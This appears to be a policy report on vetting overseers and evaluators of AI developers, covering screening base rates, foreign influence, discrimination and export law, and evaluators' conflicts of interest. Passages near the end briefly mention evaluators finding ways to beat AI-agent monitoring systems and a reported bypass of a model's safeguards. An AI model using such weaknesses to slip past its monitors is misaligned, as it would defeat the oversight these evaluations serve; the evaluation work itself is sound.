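Even a well-run check will be wrong about most of the people it flags if very few candidates are compromised. Suppose a company screens 200 candidates over several years. "Compromised" here means that the person intends to leak, or that someone else has enough of a hold on them to make them do it. The example rests on three assumptions, none of them a measurement:

- 1 in 500 candidates is compromised;
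- the check flags 30% of compromised candidates;
- it also flags 5% of everyone else.

The company should then expect, on average, 0.4 compromised people among the 200. The check would flag 30% of them, or 0.12 people, and 5% of the other 199.6, or about 10 people.

| Expected number of people | Compromised | Not compromised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.12 | 9.98 | 10.10 |
| Clean | 0.28 | 189.62 | 189.90 |
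| Total | 0.40 | 199.60 | 200.00 |

The check flags about 10 people, and each has about a 1% chance of being compromised (0.12 expected correct flags out of 10.10 expected flags in total). There is a two-in-three chance that none of the 200 people is compromised, in which case every flag is false. A clean result lowers a person's risk only from 0.20% to about 0.15%, because the check misses 70% of compromised people.

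Better detection alone would not solve this. If the check caught 90% of compromised people and flagged 5% of the rest, only about 3% of its flags would be correct, although a clean result would lower the risk to about 0.02%. Reducing false flags would improve the accuracy of flags more. If the check still caught 30% of compromised people but flagged only 1% of the rest, about 6% of its flags would be correct. Flags would also be more accurate if foreign services targeted these roles so heavily that 1 in 50 candidates was compromised. About 11% of the original check's flags would then be correct, but a clean result would still leave a risk of about 1.5%, more than seven times the risk before any check in the first example.

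When a check flags a candidate, the company should therefore tell them what it found, let them answer, and look for evidence from a different source. If a second, fully independent check with the same error rates also flagged the person, the chance that they were compromised would rise to about 7%. But two searches that both flag the same year spent in Shanghai are not independent, and a company that counts them as two warnings will be much too confident that the candidate is compromised.

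Some findings need less caution because they matter even if the candidate is not a spy. If a university confirms that it never awarded the doctorate on a candidate's CV, the candidate has probably lied. The 1% figure applies to ambiguous signs such as debts, travel and unusual contacts. If the company rejected all ten candidates flagged for such signs, it would lose about ten good overseers and catch a compromised one only about one time in eight.

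No one should get looser controls because of a clean result. An evaluator who has passed every check should still work on company computers, see only what the test requires and need a second person's approval to access the weights, because these limits also apply to compromised candidates whom the check failed to flag.

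## Screening for foreign influence without judging by nationality

*Foreign influence* means contacts, interests or pressures through which a foreign state could direct or coerce a person. A private company can't read intelligence files, so its screening depends mostly on what candidates disclose and how well it can check their answers. A candidate's nationality is little evidence of foreign influence, though it is quicker to check.

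### How a foreign state gains a hold on someone

Recruitment often starts with a contact that looks ordinary. Posters in the *SEAD 3 Toolkit* from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, warn staff in sensitive jobs that foreign intelligence services pose as legitimate contacts or colleagues. An overseer might get an invitation to speak, then a fee for a short report on published research, then a question about something unpublished. By then they have taken the money and may be afraid to tell anyone.

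Foreign money can also influence people even if the payer never asks for secrets. Someone who relies on a foreign grant or consulting fee has a reason to keep the payer happy. If they hide the arrangement from their main employer, the payer can threaten to reveal it.

Pressure on relatives can work on a completely loyal person. A police officer might visit an overseer's brother and mention that the brother's business licence is due for renewal. When an overseer travels to a country where a foreign intelligence service has power over the police, the service has a chance to search a laptop or arrange a meeting. The ODNI tells travellers in its posters to expect no privacy overseas.

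### Why citizenship is a poor guide

A foreign state can use any of these methods on its own citizens or on anyone else's. Just Security notes that China recruits through talent programmes such as Qiming and has pursued leading researchers with no ties to China. Charles Lieber, the chemist who drew a monthly salary from a Chinese university, was American. Changing citizenship doesn't remove the pressure, because a naturalised American's parents may still live in their country of origin.

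Some politicians want limits based on nationality. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the energy secretary to curb Chinese nationals' access to US national laboratories and have introduced a bill to restrict it. The senators cite more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, and China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to help with intelligence work.

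The number of visits shows how many people had some access, but not how many misused it. The argument from the law is stronger, because a Chinese citizen is more likely than most people to have relatives, property or future plans in China, which the state can use to enforce the duty. But a company can ask about such ties directly, and once it has the answers, citizenship adds much less information. A ban on Chinese citizens would also miss an American with a secret job in Beijing.

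### The "substantive contacts" test

One test based on contacts comes from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on trade in weapons and related technical data. Section 126.18 covers foreign companies, governments and international organisations that lawfully receive unclassified US defence items and want to share them with employees who are dual nationals or citizens of a third country. Under the text in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, they need no separate approval if the employees hold a clearance from the host government. Alternatively, they can have employees sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries on a restricted list. These contacts include:

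- regular travel to such a country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued allegiance to it;
- business relationships with people from it;
- a home there;
- a salary or other continuing payment from it;
- other acts that suggest the person might divert the items.

Under the section, nationality does not "in and of itself" prohibit access. But the employer must presume a risk of diversion if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the countries of greatest concern, which include China. In the rule that created the test, the State Department (2011) required employers to make "an affirmative decision to allow access" after screening. Employers must also keep the records for five years.

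An AI company can apply this test to its overseers only by analogy. The section covers foreign recipients' regular employees. According to *Export Controls*, a note on the 2011 rule by the law firm Crowell & Moring, these include full-time contractors who work exclusively for the recipient, at its facilities and under its direction. Part-time advisers and most trustees would not qualify. The section also does not authorize a US developer to share anything.

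The test has two weaknesses for this purpose. Read literally, "contact with nationals" includes a weekly call to a grandmother in Shanghai, so people would still be judged by their relatives' nationality. A company should count a contact only if it could plausibly lead to a leak. The test also ignores countries that aren't on the restricted list, although a friendly government may want a rival developer's secrets just as much.

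### The foreign-influence guidelines for clearances

US agencies use a more flexible test to decide who gets a security clearance. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD-4, contains 13 guidelines. Each lists facts that could raise a concern and facts that could mitigate it.

Guideline B covers foreign influence. A foreign relative or friend raises a concern only if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure, manipulation or exploitation. Other possible concerns are large financial interests abroad, a failure to disclose foreign associations when required, and sharing a home with someone whose ties create such a risk, whatever that person's citizenship. Mitigating facts include:

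- the relative's job and country make a conflict of loyalties unlikely;
- the contact is casual and infrequent;
- the person's ties to the United States are deep and longstanding;
- the person promptly reported approaches from foreigners, as their agency requires;
- the foreign investment is too small or routine to give anyone leverage.

Guideline C covers foreign preference, which is conduct that favours another country over the United States, such as taking a post in a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport from security officials. Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. ClearanceJobs (2017), a careers site for people with clearances, explains that exercising the rights of a foreign citizenship could disqualify a person under the 2005 rules, and calls the rewrite of this guideline the only major change in SEAD-4. Mitigating facts include foreign citizenship that came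 only from birth or parents and involvement with a low-risk country.

Applicants can pass this test despite ties that look serious. In a Department of Defense case (2017), officials questioned an applicant's trustworthiness because of ties to Afghanistan. The applicant asked for a hearing, and the official who decided the case granted them access to sensitive information.

A company shouldn't copy SEAD-4 without changes. Guideline C measures loyalty to the United States, which makes little sense for a British evaluator who owes it none. The company should instead ask whether any state could direct or coerce her into misusing what she learns. SEAD-4 also requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A company that did the same would reject many people for ties it lacked the powers to investigate.

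### The disclosure rules for researchers

US research funders already have a standard way to ask about foreign money and posts. National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), from January 2021, led to common disclosure rules for researchers who seek federal funds. Definitions from the National Science Foundation (NSF) require researchers to declare all resources that support their work, foreign or domestic, whether the money goes to them or their institution. The University of Louisville's *Disclosures & Foreign Talent Programs* adds that they must list every academic, professional or honorary position, including unpaid ones.

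This approach suits overseers because everyone discloses all their ties, foreign or domestic. An American with a fellowship in Ohio fills in the same box as one with a fellowship in Wuhan, and nobody has to decide in advance which ties count as suspicious.

The rules also define a foreign talent recruitment programme as an effort that a foreign government organises, manages or funds to recruit scientists, technologists or students (quoted in University of Michigan, *Foreign Talent Recruitment Program*, 2024). Federal staff may not join government-sponsored programmes of this kind, according to the White House science office (OSTP, 2021). For other researchers, the contract's terms matter most. Vanderbilt University's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs Definitions* (2025) lists warning signs that include a contract the person can't end except in extraordinary circumstances, and duties that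 substantially duplicate work on a federal grant. For an overseer, the equivalent of such duplication would be a foreign contract to study the same safeguards that the developer wants reviewed.

The guidance also requires agencies to apply NSPM-33 without discrimination, including against ethnic and racial minorities, according to COSSA's *OSTP Releases Guidance for NSPM-33, Long Awaited Research Security Roadmap*.

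### A procedure for every candidate

The questions below combine the three schemes. The five-year period is a suggestion, and a company could choose a longer one for people who will handle model weights.

| Question | Evidence to seek | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| What posts, grants, fees and honorary titles have you had in the past five years, anywhere? | Contracts, and affiliations and funding notes in publications, in every language the candidate publishes in | What does the contract require? Can you end it? Does your main employer know? |
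| Do you have property or a business that depends on a government's goodwill? | A signed declaration and company registers | Could you afford to lose it? |
| Could a government put pressure on you through someone close to you? | Mainly the candidate's own account, without investigating the relatives | Has anyone tried? Whom would you tell? |
| Has anyone offered you money or favours for information that wasn't public? | Messages, and any report to an employer at the time | What did they ask for, and what did you do? |
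| Has anyone else paid for your travel abroad, and where will you travel during this work? | Invitations and conference programmes | Who paid, whom did you meet, and which devices did you carry? |

A tier 1 trustee needs to answer only the first two questions, as part of the declaration of interests. Tier 2 candidates can answer all five in writing, with a short call if something is unclear. Everyone at tier 3 or above should have an interview.

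The interviewer should ask the general questions again before mentioning anything the screening firm has found. This gives an honest person the chance to fill a gap in the form, and the company learns whether they do. SEAD-4 treats a prompt correction as mitigating if the person makes it before anyone confronts them with the facts. After the general questions, the interviewer should describe each discrepancy, hear the explanation and ask for a document that would support it.

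Follow-up questions should depend on the candidate's answers, never on a name, accent or birthplace. If the interviewer records the reason for each question, a reviewer can later check whether candidates with Chinese or Iranian names had to explain ties that other candidates weren't asked about.

### What discrimination law allows

US law gives companies another reason to treat candidates alike, but the main federal laws cover different people.

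Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts regardless of race. It binds private companies, and the Supreme Court has read "race" to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics. It is the law most likely to help an outside overseer because it protects people who aren't employees. It covers self-employed evaluators and paid advisers, and probably trustees who serve under a contract, though an unpaid trustee might have to prove that a contract existed. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 1981 also bars private companies from discriminating by citizenship, and the one that covers California reads the law broadly.

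Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, religion, sex or national origin. It protects employees and job applicants, so it usually doesn't cover trustees, outside directors or independent contractors. An evaluator embedded in an AI company can rely on it against their own employer, such as METR. Some courts would also let the evaluator sue the AI company if it interfered with that job. Title VII doesn't bar discrimination by citizenship itself, but a company can't use a citizenship rule to disguise rejecting people by national origin.

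Title VII's national security exception is narrow. It applies only when a federal statute or presidential order sets up a security programme, the programme imposes a requirement on the job or the premises, and the person doesn't meet it. The exception covers an evaluator who can't get the clearance for a classified test, but not one who fails a requirement that comes only from a developer's own policy, even if the developer's models are very dangerous.

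Immigration law separately bans employers with at least four staff from discriminating by citizenship in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not people on temporary work visas. An employer may require citizenship to comply with a law, regulation, presidential order or government contract. This ban also doesn't cover trustees or genuine contractors.

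These laws may therefore give little protection to a foreign adviser whom a company rejects purely because of citizenship. The company would still have to show that it wasn't using citizenship as a stand-in for ancestry. It would also need a different policy in the United Kingdom, where equality law treats nationality as part of race.

### Why a good vetting result may not be enough

A company that vets people by their conduct may still have to consider their nationality under export law. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum. In Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that deemed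 exports can happen through contractors as well as employees.

On 12 June 2026 the government applied this idea to whole AI models when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which required a licence before the company gave either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

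The government relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) quotes a second letter, which exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. That wording doesn't mention trustees or advisers who don't work for any organisation on the list. A foreign trustee would apparently still have needed a licence to use the model, while a foreign engineer at Anthropic did not. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

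The order may have gone beyond the government's powers. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but a company facing criminal penalties can't wait for a court to decide. Just Security warns that the government could impose a similar order on any developer's next model.

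A regulation that took effect on 19 November has since removed the specific export control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Older controls on technical information remain, and the results of a weapons test could fall under them. Just Security explains that licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries but not for Chinese nationals, and that the government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for ITAR data. Where a licence is possible, each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

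A company should therefore judge whether a candidate is trustworthy separately from whether export-control rules restrict what they can see. The people who judge trustworthiness don't need to know the candidate's citizenship. An export-control specialist can check whether the material might need a licence and, only if it might, ask whether the candidate is a foreign person. If so, the company can apply for a licence or remove the controlled parts.

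### Two invented candidates

Suppose a developer wants Lin Yue, a Chinese citizen on a US work visa, to read the full results of its tests on biological weapons, which is tier 2 access. She took her doctorate at a Chinese state university in 2013 and has received no money and held no title from China since. Her mother, a retired teacher, lives in Chengdu, where Lin visits her every other year. She puts all of this on the form.

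Read literally, section 126.18 would create a presumption against Lin because of her visits and calls. Under SEAD-4, the better question is whether anyone could use her mother to pressure her. Someone could, since even a mother without a government job is within reach of the police. But the company knows about the risk and can plan for it. Lin can read the results on a company computer in a closed room, keep no copies, and agree to report any approach to her or her family.

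The law may be a bigger obstacle. If the results contain ITAR technical data, she almost certainly can't read those parts, however trustworthy she is. The company could give her a version without them, or ask someone else to do the work.

Daniel Harper is an American-born security researcher with no relatives abroad. The developer wants him to work as a tier 3 evaluator, looking for ways around the safeguards of an unreleased model. His criminal and credit records are clean, and his CV lists one job, at an American university. But the screening firm finds a paper that also lists him as affiliated with a state-owned AI laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, and the laboratory pays him $9,000 a month.

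He would have passed a nationality test. He would also have passed the substantive-contacts test, because the Emirates are not on the restricted list. As a US citizen he needs no export licence, so nobody would have looked at his case for that reason either. The only warning is one line in one paper, which a hurried search could have missed.

The company also can't tell at first what the line means. Visiting posts are common among academics, and he may have used an old CV. If he mentions the laboratory when the interviewer repeats the general question, and then hands over the contract, the company can treat the post as an ordinary outside interest and decide whether he must give it up. It should be much more worried if he denies having other posts until he sees the paper.

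In either case, the interviewer should ask whether his university knows. If it doesn't, the laboratory could damage his career by telling the university. Resigning from the laboratory would end the payments but not that threat, which would last until he told the university himself.

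## Finding ties to rival developers, investors and the company itself

The developer would need to know that a laboratory pays Daniel Harper $9,000 a month even if that laboratory were in Ohio, because any laboratory that builds AI models is a potential rival.

A *conflict of interest* is a tie that could bias a person's judgment or give them a reason to misuse what they learn. Ties to a rival mainly threaten secrecy, while ties to the company under review mainly threaten independence, because the overseer may go easy on it. The company can withhold its training methods from an adviser who owns shares in a rival, but if she owns shares in the company itself, showing her less would only make her judgment worse.

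The depth of the checks should differ too. The access tiers are a good guide to how deeply to check for leak risks, because people can't leak information they haven't seen. Checks for bias should be deeper when others rely more on the person's judgment, because bias then does more harm. A trustee who reads two-page summaries and helps choose the board therefore needs only a light check for ties to rivals, but a thorough one for ties to the company.

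A developer has strong reason to look for a candidate overseer's ties to rivals, but much less reason to look for ties to itself, since a friendly overseer is convenient. Yet ties to itself are easier to check, because it has lists of its own shareholders, contractors and former staff. It has to rely largely on the candidate's own disclosures to find ties to rivals.

Conflict screening also gives developers a respectable excuse to reject critics. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases gets to approve each member of its outside assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.

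### The ties to ask about

The foreign-influence form already asks about posts, grants and fees in the past five years. A few more questions cover the rest.

| Tie | What to ask about | Danger if the tie is to a rival | Danger if the tie is to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, options and funds | Direct holdings in AI developers and their large investors, and funds that specialise in AI | A leak could raise the value of the holding | A bad finding could lower it |
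| Employment | Past and present jobs, unsold equity, continuing duties to a former employer, and job talks | The person may want to impress an employer | The person may not want to criticise former or future colleagues |
| Grants and donors | Who pays for the person's work, and what the donor has invested in | The donor may expect inside information | The donor may lose money from a bad finding |
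| Other business | Contracts, joint sales and free computing | The rival may be a client worth pleasing | A harsh report could cost the person or their firm income |
| Close family | A partner's job and large holdings, and whether a parent, sibling or adult child works for a developer | The person may talk too freely at home | A finding could hurt a relative's career |
| Public commitments | Lawsuits, paid testimony and formal roles in campaigns | The person may owe the rival support | The person may need the company to be right, or wrong |

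People can still have obligations to a former employer. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company. A company should therefore ask to see any agreement that still limits what a former employee can say, as well as asking for the dates of the job.

The prospect of a job can influence someone as much as a job they already have. An offer to buy an organisation can influence it in the same way. Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models, is one of the four assessors OpenAI took on in November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests its owners care about something besides money, but they also know what a good relationship with OpenAI might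 be worth. Goodfire's planned work is closer to consulting than to an audit, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Donors are harder to trace than employers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the former White House adviser David Sacks and other critics doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism because an investor in Anthropic may be neither. In the United States, a charity's public tax return usually leaves out its donors' names, but a private foundation's return lists the grants it makes. A screener should therefore check foundations' returns as well as the evaluator's. Money given through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity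 that pays out grants on a donor's suggestion, may not be publicly traceable to the donor.

A company should ask about close friends and housemates as well as relatives. NPR reports that METR also disclosed working out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Sharing a workspace with people from the company can make it socially harder to write a harsh report, and a share register wouldn't reveal this tie. The arrangement isn't misconduct, though, and an evaluator may learn useful things there.

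When vetters check an expert's public commitments, they should count a paid role in a dispute as a conflict of interest, but not an opinion. For example, California has sued OpenAI over its safety record, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An expert hired to testify for either side shouldn't evaluate OpenAI's models at the same time, but one who only wrote in favor of the suit could.

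### How evaluators handle payment

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they test. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks they should. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organisation says it generally asks for fair market pay, under four rules:

- it refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome;
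- it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate;
- it recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation;
- it refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

*Recusal* means standing aside from particular matters while keeping the role. The third rule is sensible, but as published it sets no minimum size for a financial interest and doesn't mention a spouse's shares. The first rule prevents a bonus for a favourable result, but an evaluator might still soften a report in the hope of another contract.

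METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover the cost of an assessment. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should eventually come from a shared pool or governments.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on developers for access, as METR has acknowledged it does. Reuters reported in October 2026 on how METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, wrote their account of the Hugging Face incident. The two groups stood by their findings and said that, beyond its redactions, OpenAI's feedback removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and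 redacting. This is unusually direct evidence that the need for access can shape a report even when the evaluator does not depend on a fee.

Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose a *cooling-off period*, a set time that must pass between working for a company and auditing it, or the reverse. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some contributors to the paper are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if auditing grew, although the proposals would also restrict them.

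### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries and would bring that perspective to testing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation.

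Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help companies adopt its Claude models, along with training in Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore has a reason to protect Anthropic's reputation and also works closely with Anthropic's main rival. NPR found that the press releases on the evaluation work did not mention the possible conflict of interest.

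On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter, organised by evaluators, asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". By October it had more than 200 signatures. According to The Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and that no reward should depend on what it finds. The letter also calls for evaluators to control their own findings, get broad access and be protected from retaliation, Reuters reports.

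Nothing public suggests that Accenture breaks the first or third condition. It seems very unlikely to meet the second, because a joint business group with 30,000 trained staff is significant in any ordinary sense. The problem is difficult to avoid because Anthropic says it chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which Accenture gained by selling AI services to them.

Accenture's size is a reasonable defence of the appointment. It takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business, which a small nonprofit with one large client could not. But a large firm's total revenue is weak evidence of the incentives of the people involved. If the head of the joint group could lose a bonus over a harsh report, she has a reason to complain to Faculty's managers. Accenture could reduce this risk by keeping the joint group out of the evaluation, publishing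 how much it earns from Anthropic, and making sure that nobody on the Faculty team is paid according to Claude sales.

Publication rights matter more when an evaluator has a conflict. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while building a working relationship with them. If Faculty counts as a new firm, readers of a mild report won't be able to tell whether the model did well, Accenture held back criticism or Anthropic asked for changes.

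### What older conflict rules would catch

Accountants, government officials and company directors have had detailed conflict-of-interest rules for decades. The rules for accountants and officials don't apply to AI evaluators, but a company could borrow from them. The rule for directors already applies to AI companies above a certain size.

Rule 2-01 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disqualifies an accountant from auditing a public company if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the accountant couldn't be impartial. It also bans specific ties. The firm, the people working on the audit and their immediate families can't directly own any of the client's shares. The firm can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Apart from providing professional services or being an ordinary customer, it also can't have a direct business relationship with the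 client, such as a joint group that promotes the client's products.

The rule is more flexible about other relatives. An auditor's sister can work for the client, but not in a job that influences its accounts. Similarly, a check on an AI evaluator would disregard a sister who works in the developer's catering department, but not one who runs its safety tests. Someone who has left the client to join the audit firm can't help audit the period when they worked for the client. An AI company could likewise keep a former employee from evaluating any model she helped to build.

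Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for a federal official in the executive branch to take part in a matter that affects their financial interests. It also counts the interests of the official's spouse, minor children, outside employer and any organisation they are negotiating a job with. Exemptions let officials keep up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares if the companies are parties to the matter, or $25,000 if the matter only affects them. Officials can hold any amount in a diversified fund. The exemptions for small holdings do not cover private companies, so even a few hundred dollars of private stock could disqualify an official.

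Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from being a director or senior officer of two competing companies above a certain size, with exceptions if the competing sales are small. It would stop a director of one frontier developer from joining another's board. Antitrust agencies say it can also apply when one investor places different people on the boards of two rivals. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are neither directors nor officers of Anthropic, so Section 8 does not clearly bar them from joining a rival's board. It also does not cover advisers or evaluators.

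The table applies the three rules to overseers as if each covered them.

| Tie | SEC auditor rule | Federal ethics law | Clayton Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's employer has a joint business with the developer | Caught | Caught if the evaluation could affect the employer's income | Not covered |
| The evaluator's husband owns $10,000 of the developer's shares | Caught | Caught while the shares are private, allowed once they trade publicly | Not covered |
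| The evaluator is discussing a job with the developer | Largely left to professional standards | Caught | Not covered |
| A director sits on a rival's board | Not covered | Caught if a decision affects the rival | Caught |
| An evaluation firm works for two rivals at once | Allowed | Usually allowed | Not covered |

The auditor rule is the best model for embedded evaluators because it covers both the firm and the individual, but it should also include the federal law's provision on job talks. None of the three does much about friendships or stops a firm from serving two rivals.

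State lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI auditors. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw the designation if a material change compromised a body's independence from the industry. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Whoever applies such laws, or runs the audits under Illinois's SB 315, will need definitions of independence as detailed as the SEC's, because the word "independent" in a statute would not settle any of the cases in the table.

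### How much a shareholding matters

Suppose an evaluator named Ruth has $300,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, made up roughly 8% of that index in late 2025. At that weight, Ruth indirectly owns $24,000 of Nvidia. Her colleague Paul has no fund but owns $24,000 of Nvidia shares directly.

If Nvidia fell by 20% and nothing else changed, each of them would lose $4,800. But the older rules treat them differently. An accountant auditing Nvidia could keep Ruth's fund but would have to sell Paul's shares. The federal exemptions allow Ruth's fund at any size. Paul's shares are over the $15,000 limit if he is testing one of Nvidia's models. If he is testing another developer's model and the result merely affects Nvidia, his shares are $1,000 under the $25,000 limit, and a 5% rise in the share price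 would put them over it.

Ruth may be more exposed than Paul to bad news about AI in general. Suppose Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together make up a quarter of her fund, and an alarming discovery cuts the share prices of all four by 20%. She would lose $15,000, three times as much as Paul. The case for exempting her fund is that a single evaluation is very unlikely to cause such a fall, and that a ban would exclude almost everyone with a pension. Paul, by contrast, chose Nvidia specifically, can sell it the day before a report comes out, and may check its price every morning.

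Rules should ban overseers from trading in AI developers, their main suppliers and their large investors while they have non-public findings, whatever they owned at the start. A limit on holdings does not prevent insider trading, because someone who owns no shares can still learn of a failed safety test and bet against shares in the developer's investors before the result is public.

Shares in a large technology company can also give their owner a small indirect stake in a developer. The value of that indirect stake is the value of the shares multiplied by the fraction of the company's market value that its stake in the developer represents. In October 2025 Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, when Microsoft was worth about $4 trillion, so the stake was about 3.4% of Microsoft's value. The table shows the result for $100,000 of shares in each of three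 investors, using approximate figures from 2025.

| Shares held | Stake in a developer | Indirect holding | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of Microsoft | About $135 billion of OpenAI | About $3,400 of OpenAI | Has agreed to invest in Anthropic, and builds its own models |
| $100,000 of Alphabet | About 14% of Anthropic, or $26 billion at its September 2025 valuation | About $850 of Anthropic | Owns Google, a direct rival |
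| $100,000 of Amazon | $8 billion paid into Anthropic | At least $350 of Anthropic, and more at market value | Sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, and builds its own |

The figure for Alphabet's stake comes from court documents that The New York Times reported on in March 2025. Later funding rounds have changed the percentages and valuations, so a company should recalculate with current figures. For example, if Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and Alphabet still owned 14% of it, the indirect holding would rise from $850 to about $4,700, assuming Alphabet's own value stayed at $3 trillion.

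These stakes are tiny when held through a broad fund. If Microsoft made up 6% of Ruth's fund, she would own $18,000 of Microsoft and about $600 of OpenAI. For someone with a large direct holding, the last column of the table matters more than the size of the indirect stake. An evaluator with $100,000 of Alphabet shares would gain a little if Anthropic did well but might gain more if Google overtook it, so nobody could say with confidence whether the shares would bias her for or against Anthropic.

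A workable policy would ban any direct holding in a developer, including options and unsold employee shares, because the holding's value may depend mostly on how well the developer does. Overseers could keep diversified funds without listing them. They would disclose shares in developers' large investors and chip suppliers, and the company could look more closely at holdings above the $15,000 federal limit. Funds that specialise in AI should count as direct holdings, since the person has deliberately bet on the industry.

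### Evaluators that work for several rivals

An evaluation firm that works for several developers may carry secrets between them, even if it holds no shares in them, its staff have no relatives there and it favors none of them. Apollo Research has run pilot tests on the systems that two rivals use to monitor their AI agents. It first tested Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether an agent's next action may go ahead, and in September 2026 it tested a similar system, OpenAI's Codex auto-review. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* says that the firm is working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it found. Apollo also sells its own monitoring tool, Watcher, which gives it a commercial interest in knowing how other monitors work.

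Nothing suggests that Apollo has misused what it learned. But anyone who has beaten one monitoring system will naturally try the same trick on the next. Developers want evaluators with that experience, but it also means that OpenAI may fix a weakness because of something an evaluator worked out at Anthropic.

Whether Anthropic should mind depends on what the evaluator tells the other company. If the trick was the evaluator's own idea and Anthropic has already fixed the weakness, passing it on makes the other company's models safer and does Anthropic little harm. If the evaluator passes on how Anthropic designed its fix, or an unreleased training method it saw while testing, a rival gets the benefit of Anthropic's work without doing it. Contracts could let evaluators reuse their own methods and attacks once the developer has fixed the problem, but not anything the developer showed them. People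 forget where they first heard an idea, so this rule would work better for documents than for what evaluators remember.

Reuters reports that two measures to prevent leaks are under discussion. One would have developers' employees observe embedded teams. This would make copying harder, but staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and the developer would learn what the evaluators suspect before they finish investigating.

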